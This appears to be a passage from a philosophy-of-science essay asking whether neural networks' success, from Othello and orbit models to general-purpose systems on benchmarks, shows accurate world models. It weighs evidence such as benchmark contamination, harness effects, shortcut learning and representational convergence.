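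Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. I think this is slightly too strong. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network and the same set of test systems. If no simple formula fits the network's predictions, the program may return a different poorly fitting one each time. The result is good evidence that the predictions don't follow Newton's law, but much weaker evidence that the network contains five other laws.

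A planet's mass also has almost no effect on its own orbit, so nobody could work out the mass, and therefore the force, from the positions alone. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this. In the test on our solar system, they scaled the forces so that each planet's largest force was 1, which removes the mass from the problem. In the larger test, they included two true forces from each test system in the training data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably. The formula they recovered from that network was also wrong, with the force proportional to m₁/eʳ.

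In a smaller experiment, the researchers gave three language models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions at 450 times and the size of the force at ten of them. They did not tell the models that these ten numbers were forces. The mass doesn't change within one system, so anyone who guessed the inverse-square law could have filled in the rest by dividing a constant by the squared distance. Most of the models' answers were poor.

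Newton's law surely appeared many times in these models' training text, so they probably failed to recognise that it applied. The experiment covered only five solar systems and did not use the full inductive bias probe, and its results may not hold for newer models.

### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues ran the full test on five types of Othello network. Each network's top prediction was a legal move more than 99% of the time, but all five scored well below 1 on both measures. The transformer scored 0.70 for respecting the state and 0.62 for distinguishing it. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict Othello moves had made the network worse at telling boards apart on a new task.

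The researchers suspected that the networks were treating boards with the same legal moves as the same board. They also trained networks to predict moves in a simpler world, where a counter moves left or right along a line of five squares, or stays put. It can't move left from the leftmost square or right from the rightmost. On the three squares in between, all three moves are legal, so a network that only has to avoid illegal moves can treat those squares alike.

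Different Othello boards can have the same legal moves too. The transformer scored 0.46 at distinguishing such boards, compared with 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. All five types of network showed this gap in both worlds. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to predict the whole board, the predicted board was often wrong but still had the right legal moves.

In van Fraassen's terms, such a network is close to empirically adequate for the task of naming legal moves. It can merge two boards that have the same legal moves now but will have different ones later. This need not cause mistakes, because the network receives the full list of moves played so far every time and can work out the difference from that list when it matters.

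This result is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that a probe can read nearly every square of the board from the network. Their probe tests whether that information is present, but not whether the network relies on it when learning something new from a few examples, which is what the inductive bias probe tests. A network could encode nearly the whole board and still rely on which moves are legal when it learns.

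The networks did benefit from what they had learned about the board. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned transformers to tell whether black or white had more discs, the one that had already learned to predict moves was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that started untrained. So the evidence is compatible with these networks having learned a good deal about the board, though it is against the claim that they use the board as their basic description of the game.

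### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit network failed because of how Vafa and colleagues had set it up. Dividing a coordinate into 7,000 symbols leaves the network with no initial information about which symbols are neighbours. Liu and colleagues checked whether the network published by Vafa's group had learned this in training. A linear probe recovered each coordinate from the network's encoding of the symbols with an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clusters. Liu and colleagues think the network could hardly have learned forces without a good map of distances, though they accept that it may have stored one in a form that a linear probe can't read.

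They therefore gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. This let small errors build up as a network fed its predictions back into itself, so simulated planets often fell into the sun or flew away. To prevent this, they added random errors to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with imperfect inputs. With a suitable amount of random error, these networks predicted orbits better than networks that used symbols.

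The last change was to the context length, the number of past positions that the network receives as input. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the size and shape of the planet's ellipse better (R² of about 0.998) than the force (about 0.9). With only two, they recovered the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9).

We can see why from the way Newton's theory predicts a planet's next position:

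next position ≈ current position + (current position − previous position) + (time step)² × acceleration

Without any force, the planet would repeat its last movement and travel in a straight line. The force accelerates the planet towards the sun, which bends its path. Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1 at a speed of 1, and the time step is 0.2, as in Liu and colleagues' simulations. It was at (0.980, −0.199) one step ago and is now at (1, 0). Repeating the last movement would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The acceleration towards the sun is 1, so we move this point 1 × 0.2² = 0.04 towards the sun and get (0.980, 0.199). To three decimal places, that is the planet's true next position.

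A network given only two positions has little other information to use, so it has to calculate something like the force. A network given 100 positions can find the ellipse that fits them all and continue along it.

The networks with long contexts also predicted orbits more accurately, even though their model was less fundamental. Liu and colleagues explain that an ellipse fitted to many positions is less sensitive to an error in any one of them. Similarly, weather networks gave better forecasts when they left out the small, fast processes behind the butterfly effect.

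However, these results don't show that Vafa and colleagues were wrong. Liu and colleagues simulated one planet and a sun of fixed mass, so the acceleration depends only on the planet's position, and the network never has to deal with different masses. They also used linear probes rather than the inductive bias probe, so they haven't shown that a network with a context of two would use forces when learning a new task.

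They describe their three changes as simple and general. But they chose a context length of two because they already knew that Newton's equations need only a position and a velocity, which can be calculated from two positions. Someone studying an unknown system would have to try different lengths, and would choose longer ones because they give lower prediction error.

### Is the ellipse model false?

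In Liu and colleagues' simulations, a single planet moves around a fixed sun, so every orbit is an exact ellipse. A network that encodes the right ellipse describes the orbit correctly. In the real solar system, the planets pull on one another, so their orbits are only approximately elliptical, and Newton's law explains the deviations. Kepler's description is therefore true in the simulation and approximately true of the real planets. It's less general than Newton's, but a selective realist could still say that the network's success supports it.

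The difference matters when conditions change, such as when a spacecraft fires its engine and moves onto a new ellipse. A network that uses only the last two positions should soon be right again, while one that fits an ellipse to 100 positions would predict badly because some of them come from before the engine fired. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a model based on forces would work in situations radically unlike the training data. Their network with a context of two might also fail for a planet much further from the sun than any in its training data.

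"Fundamental" is also a matter of degree. Freeborn describes a progression from Tycho Brahe, who could predict Mars for a short time from his tables, to Kepler, who derived such tables from an ellipse, to Newton, who derived the ellipse from a force. Newton could not explain why the force weakens with the square of the distance, which Gauss later related to the way a field spreads out evenly in three dimensions. Each of them understood more than the one before. If we say that a network has no world model because it has ellipses and not forces, we should say the same of Kepler, even though he understood something about how planets move.

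### Real but fragmented understanding

Freeborn calls his view of deep networks the "Fractured Understanding Hypothesis" because he thinks they typically track real regularities with a patchwork of local solutions rather than a few general principles. Their internal variables also tend to differ from the ones scientists would choose, as with "mine" and "yours".

Freeborn gives an example of a network changing from a patchwork to a principle. The task is to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 110 and 5 make 2. Freeborn trained a network on 60% of the possible pairs. It soon got nearly all of these right but did badly on the rest. Much later in training, its accuracy on the remaining pairs suddenly rose to almost 100%. At first, the network had largely memorised separate answers. A mathematical analysis showed that, by the end, its outputs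 depended on the sum of the two numbers in a simple, regular way.

Freeborn describes the difference with a term from the philosopher Ioannis Votsis, who calls a theory "monstrous" if it merely joins claims that don't support one another. Before the change, a correct answer for 110 and 5 was almost no evidence that the network could add 60 and 70. After it, each correct answer was evidence that the network had learned the rule, and therefore that it would get other sums right.

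If a network is a patchwork of separate pieces, each success may support only the piece that produced it and be little evidence about the next case. Similarly, Ptolemy's success in predicting Mars was weak evidence for the circles he used for Jupiter. A long record of correct predictions is much better evidence of general accuracy if we have independent reason to think the same internal structure produced them all.

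Freeborn gives three reasons why patchworks should be common. A large network can fit its data in many piecemeal ways. Training improves the network in small steps, so it may find local solutions before general ones. Once the predictions are good enough, there is little pressure to replace the local solutions. In the addition example, training included a penalty for large internal numbers, which favours simpler solutions. Earlier research found that without this penalty, such networks keep memorising.

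Designers can also build the general principle into a network. Freeborn trained two networks on a small set of Brahe's observations of Mars. One fitted curves directly to the planet's changing position in the sky. The other had to describe the orbit as an ellipse and calculate the position from that. This second network estimated the eccentricity, or how far the ellipse departs from a circle, as 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093. But Freeborn grants that his design supplied much of Kepler's insight in advance. Someone who already understood the physics had made the decisive choice, as with the context length in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

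The hypothesis is hard to refute because Freeborn claims only that fragmented understanding is common, without estimating how common. His explanation is easier to test. If he is right, networks' understanding should become more unified when engineers penalise complicated solutions or build in suitable constraints, and less unified when engineers remove these measures. He also points out that much human understanding is fragmented. For example, a physicist catches a ball without using Newton's equations, and would probably miss it on the Moon, where gravity is weaker.

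## Does wide competence in general-purpose AI systems show that their world models are accurate?

The Othello and orbit networks each performed one task. A general-purpose AI system, such as the model behind ChatGPT, uses the same network for many very different tasks, so its success looks more like the success of molecular theory across Perrin's experiments.

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI, the model scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100% on the security benchmark ExploitBench. OpenAI also reports that it leads in operating computers and in professional work. It can work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. Two months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics,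 with help from the company's model Claude.

A system with a badly inaccurate world model might do one task well by luck or by a trick. But it would seem a miracle if such a system could find security holes, do professional work and win games it had never encountered. A realist can therefore argue that an approximately accurate world model best explains such wide competence. As with Perrin's measurements, the argument's strength depends on whether something other than accuracy could have produced all these successes.

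### Do the benchmarks test different things?

The research organisation Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same AI models. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. So a model's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank on a benchmark in another category nearly as well as on one in the same category.

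Researchers also look for a single underlying factor that accounts for most of the differences between models' scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) puts the figure at 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. In human intelligence tests, the figure is usually 40 to 60%.

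Benchmarks rank models similarly partly because newer models are better at almost everything. Even two benchmarks with nothing in common would rank a 2023 model below a 2025 one. Krakauer found that the main factor's share fell from 92% for models released between early 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released after September 2024, although the later figure is based on only four models.

Psychologists have argued about the same pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman proposed that a single general intelligence contributes to all test scores. Godfrey Thomson replied that the scores would also correlate if each test drew on many small abilities and the tests overlapped. Suppose people have 100 unrelated skills and no general ability, and each test draws equally on 70 of those skills, picked at random. Two tests will share about 49 skills, so their scores will have a correlation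 of about 49/70, or 0.7, which is close to Epoch AI's figure.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a similar choice for AI, between a "deep" world, where one ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, and a "contingent" world, where the abilities are separate and developers improve all of them because customers want them all. Scores would look much the same in both. The essay finds slight evidence for the contingent world in a second, smaller factor it calls "Claudiness". Anthropic's models were relatively good at long tasks that involve using a computer, and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had worked hard on coding of this kind, and the improvement did not carry over to mathematics.

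A single accurate world model would fit the deep world best. In the contingent world, a system would be more like the patchwork Freeborn describes.

These correlations aren't enough to determine exactly how much to discount a long list of successes, because they don't measure how often an *inaccurate* system that passes one test also passes another. But when Google published a table in which its Gemini 3 model led on 19 benchmarks, those successes were clearly not independent, so they count for much less than 19 independent ones would.

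### Had the models seen the answers?

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, was for some time a standard test of whether AI systems can repair software. The system receives a description of the problem and the faulty code, writes a fix, and succeeds if the repaired program passes hidden tests. The best score had reached 80.9% by February 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would stop reporting results.

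OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original programmer's fix or specific details of the problem. Gemini produced one fix, with the exact line numbers, when given only the task's identification number. A correct answer to such a problem is not a novel success in Musgrave's sense, because the answer was in the training data.

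Experienced engineers also reviewed 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model had not solved consistently. They found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of these, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. In one case, the hidden tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the problem description. A programmer who fixes the fault but chooses another name will fail. Anyone who passes has probably seen and remembered the answer, so success on this problem is little evidence of skill.

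OpenAI concluded from the audit that further gains on this benchmark increasingly reflect how much of it was in a model's training data. It did not measure how much of any model's score came from memorization, and the audit doesn't show that these models are bad at repairing software.

### Theorems that nobody had proved

Contamination of this kind can't explain the solution of an open mathematical problem, since no published solution exists to memorise. Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof, after dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers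 had accepted it.

None of these checks concerns Claude. Mathematicians can accept the theorem without believing anything about the system that helped to find it. But we can't check a network's prediction of tomorrow's weather until tomorrow, so until then we have to rely on the network's track record.

Failed attempts at a proof do little harm, because a computer can check each one and a mathematician can discard whatever it rejects. One correct proof therefore does not show that the system is usually right. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge's work with AI produced over 250,000 pages. Nobody could get a valid proof of this length by guessing and discarding the failures, so the result is still very good evidence of mathematical skill.

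Success in mathematics is much weaker evidence that an AI system has an accurate model of anything else than that it has an accurate model of mathematics. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* suggests that this kind of intelligence may not extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and coding. If so, AI models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

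Formal checking also has limits. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study of OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code does not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a correct solution, but checking the code did not verify the argument that readers would find in the paper.

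### How much of the success belongs to the model?

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of simple turn-based games in which players have to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. To test an AI model on it, researchers need a harness, software that passes information between the model and the game. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, gives results for two harnesses. With the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its own hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the software condenses long histories.

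| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the Provider Adapter harness at the lowest setting than with the Standard harness at the highest. The model also matters a great deal. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Yet OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game with OpenAI's own harness, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

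Le Verrier's success with Neptune supported everything he used, taken together, and Astra's score likewise supports the combination of model and software. The lower score is not good evidence that Astra failed to understand the games. Someone who forgot everything she hadn't written down might lose a game whose rules she had worked out an hour earlier.

For these games, researchers can read Astra's notes, so they don't have to infer a world model from success alone. Astra invented a shorthand that recorded where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. When researchers also let it write programs, it wrote separate ones for a maze game's walls, fights and moving patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, which would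 be hard to do by blind trial and error.

This is strong evidence that Astra can build accurate models of small, unfamiliar worlds. ARC Prize cautions that the games have fixed, deterministic rules and definite goals, and do not represent the real world's complexity. A good model of such a game is also weak evidence about the accuracy of what Astra learned in training about subjects such as medicine or economics.

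### Knowledge that people had already written down

Zhu notes that the training text of general-purpose AI systems contains extensive descriptions of events, actions and consequences. So a rival explanation of their success is that they reproduce and recombine what people have written. If so, their accuracy is inherited from the people who wrote the text. Similarly, someone who has never travelled but has memorised a good atlas can answer most questions about the world's geography, and her answers are right because surveyors did their work well.

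If this explanation is right, a system may still contain a great deal of accurate information. A chemist who asks for the boiling point of ethanol needs the right figure, whoever measured it. But the system's success would not be new evidence for what it has learned. If 100 people study the same atlas, their agreement about the course of a river is no better evidence than the atlas itself. We also shouldn't expect the system to be right about matters on which nobody has written anything reliable.

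A language model can also inherit errors from its training data. A model trained only on physics published before 1880 could use Fresnel's equations to calculate correctly how much light a pane of glass reflects, but its answers would describe the ether just as confidently. Someone who concluded from the calculations that its whole world model was accurate would repeat the mistake of the physicists who inferred from the success of their optics that the ether existed.

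Freeborn thinks we should first ask whether a language model understands human language, and only then whether understanding language gives it an understanding of the world. The two questions need different kinds of evidence. A general knowledge test is poor evidence on the second, because a model could learn the answers from text alone.

The explanation works less well for ARC-AGI-3, where the player has to discover each game's rules, and for new theorems. Even there, people may have supplied the methods. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, the equations physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten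 believes that "ten Balabans" would have finished the work by the 1990s.

A result can be new and still draw heavily on inherited methods. Witten sees no comparable groundwork for an AI system to use on the other half of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the masses of particles, and he guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". If a model solved it soon, inherited methods would explain less of AI's success in mathematics than he supposes.

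### The record of shortcuts

Some earlier AI systems scored well by using a shortcut, a feature that gives right answers on the usual tests but isn't what the task is about. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues studied networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The networks could identify almost perfectly which hospital an image came from, which was a useful clue because pneumonia was much more common in one hospital's images. The next year, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues found that a program recognised horses partly by a tag in the corner of the photographs. When they added the tag to a picture of a car, the program classified it as a horse.

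Tests of language had similar faults. In one benchmark, a system had to decide whether the second of two sentences followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. In 2018, researchers found that a program given only the second sentence was right about two-thirds of the time, twice the rate expected from guessing.

One could argue from such cases, by pessimistic induction, that because many AI systems with high scores relied on shortcuts, today's probably do too. This applies Laudan's argument to AI by analogy, without counting systems, and it has the weakness that Lewis found in the original. Researchers publish a shortcut when they find one but seldom report that a network had none, so the published cases don't show how common shortcuts are. Most of these cases also involve systems built for a single task.

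The success of a general-purpose system is harder to explain by shortcuts, because a shortcut that helps with one task, such as using a hospital's mark to classify an X-ray, is no help in operating a computer. No single shortcut could account for such wide competence, but many together might, with a different one for each benchmark. Memorised fixes served as shortcuts on SWE-bench Verified, so newer systems have this problem too.

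The cases refute the claim that a high score is enough to show accuracy, but they are nearly useless for estimating how many present systems are inaccurate. To get a better estimate, researchers could pick high-scoring systems at random, remove or alter the suspected clues, and count how many then fail. This would directly estimate the share of successful systems that rely on those clues, though it would miss any shortcut nobody had suspected.

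### Why do separately trained models resemble one another?

When two independent surveys of a coastline agree, it is probably because both are accurate. Similarly, the Platonic representation hypothesis, proposed by Minyoung Huh and colleagues in 2024, says that as AI models become more capable, their internal representations become more alike, even if one model learns from images and another from text. They thought this was because the models were all approaching the same statistical model of reality, and they compared the idea to convergent realism, the view that science is converging on the truth.

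*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that the hypothesis's supporters measure whether two models place similar items close together. For example, researchers might give an image model 1,000 photographs and a language model the captions. For each photograph, they list the ten others that the image model encodes most similarly. They then do the same for its caption using the language model, and count how many items appear on both lists. The lists from unrelated models would overlap by about 1%.

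*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but finds no consensus about what the models are converging on. Two re-tests have narrowed the claim in opposite directions. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected the scores for chance similarity. Similarity in which items are close neighbours still increased with model size, but most of the increase in similarity of overall arrangement disappeared. *Back into Plato's Cave* found that agreement about close neighbours collapses with a larger set of items, and inferred that models share only coarse structure.

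*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that both results depend partly on the method. If researchers add more items but still compare only the ten nearest neighbours of each, those neighbours lie closer together and the comparison becomes more demanding. The correction for chance can also remove the agreement about overall arrangement when researchers apply it to the best match among many layers of the networks. Whether models converge on the same overall arrangement therefore remains open.

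Even firm agreement between models might have a cause other than accuracy. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models had an average similarity of 0.864 before training, when they had learned nothing, and 0.612 after it, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. It attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared designs and data. The drop is weaker evidence against accuracy than it appears, because untrained models can be alike without representing anything. Two blank sheets of paper are more alike than two maps of Paris, but only the maps' similarity is evidence about Paris. The study also finds that models are most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning fails. This is a stronger objection to treating agreement as a sign of accuracy, since accuracy ought to produce agreement where models succeed.

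*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared how four models group concepts. Three of them reliably grouped concepts related by topic, but only one reliably grouped synonyms that look different. Because words on the same topic often occur together in text, the study suggests that the models' similarity comes largely from patterns in shared training data, though it leaves the question open. *The Concept of Representation in ML* adds that some of the measured agreement may be only chance correlation, which becomes easier to find as models grow.

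Perrin's three values from radium agreed partly because all of them used Rutherford's count of alpha particles. Similarly, if language models learn from much the same web pages, an error common to those pages could appear in all of them. Photographs and captions are more independent of each other, but people decided both what to photograph and what to write about it. Better evidence would come from models whose sources have as little in common as Perrin's infrared radiation and grains of resin. For example, researchers could test whether a language model and a network that has learned only from scientific instruments represent the same quantities in the same way.
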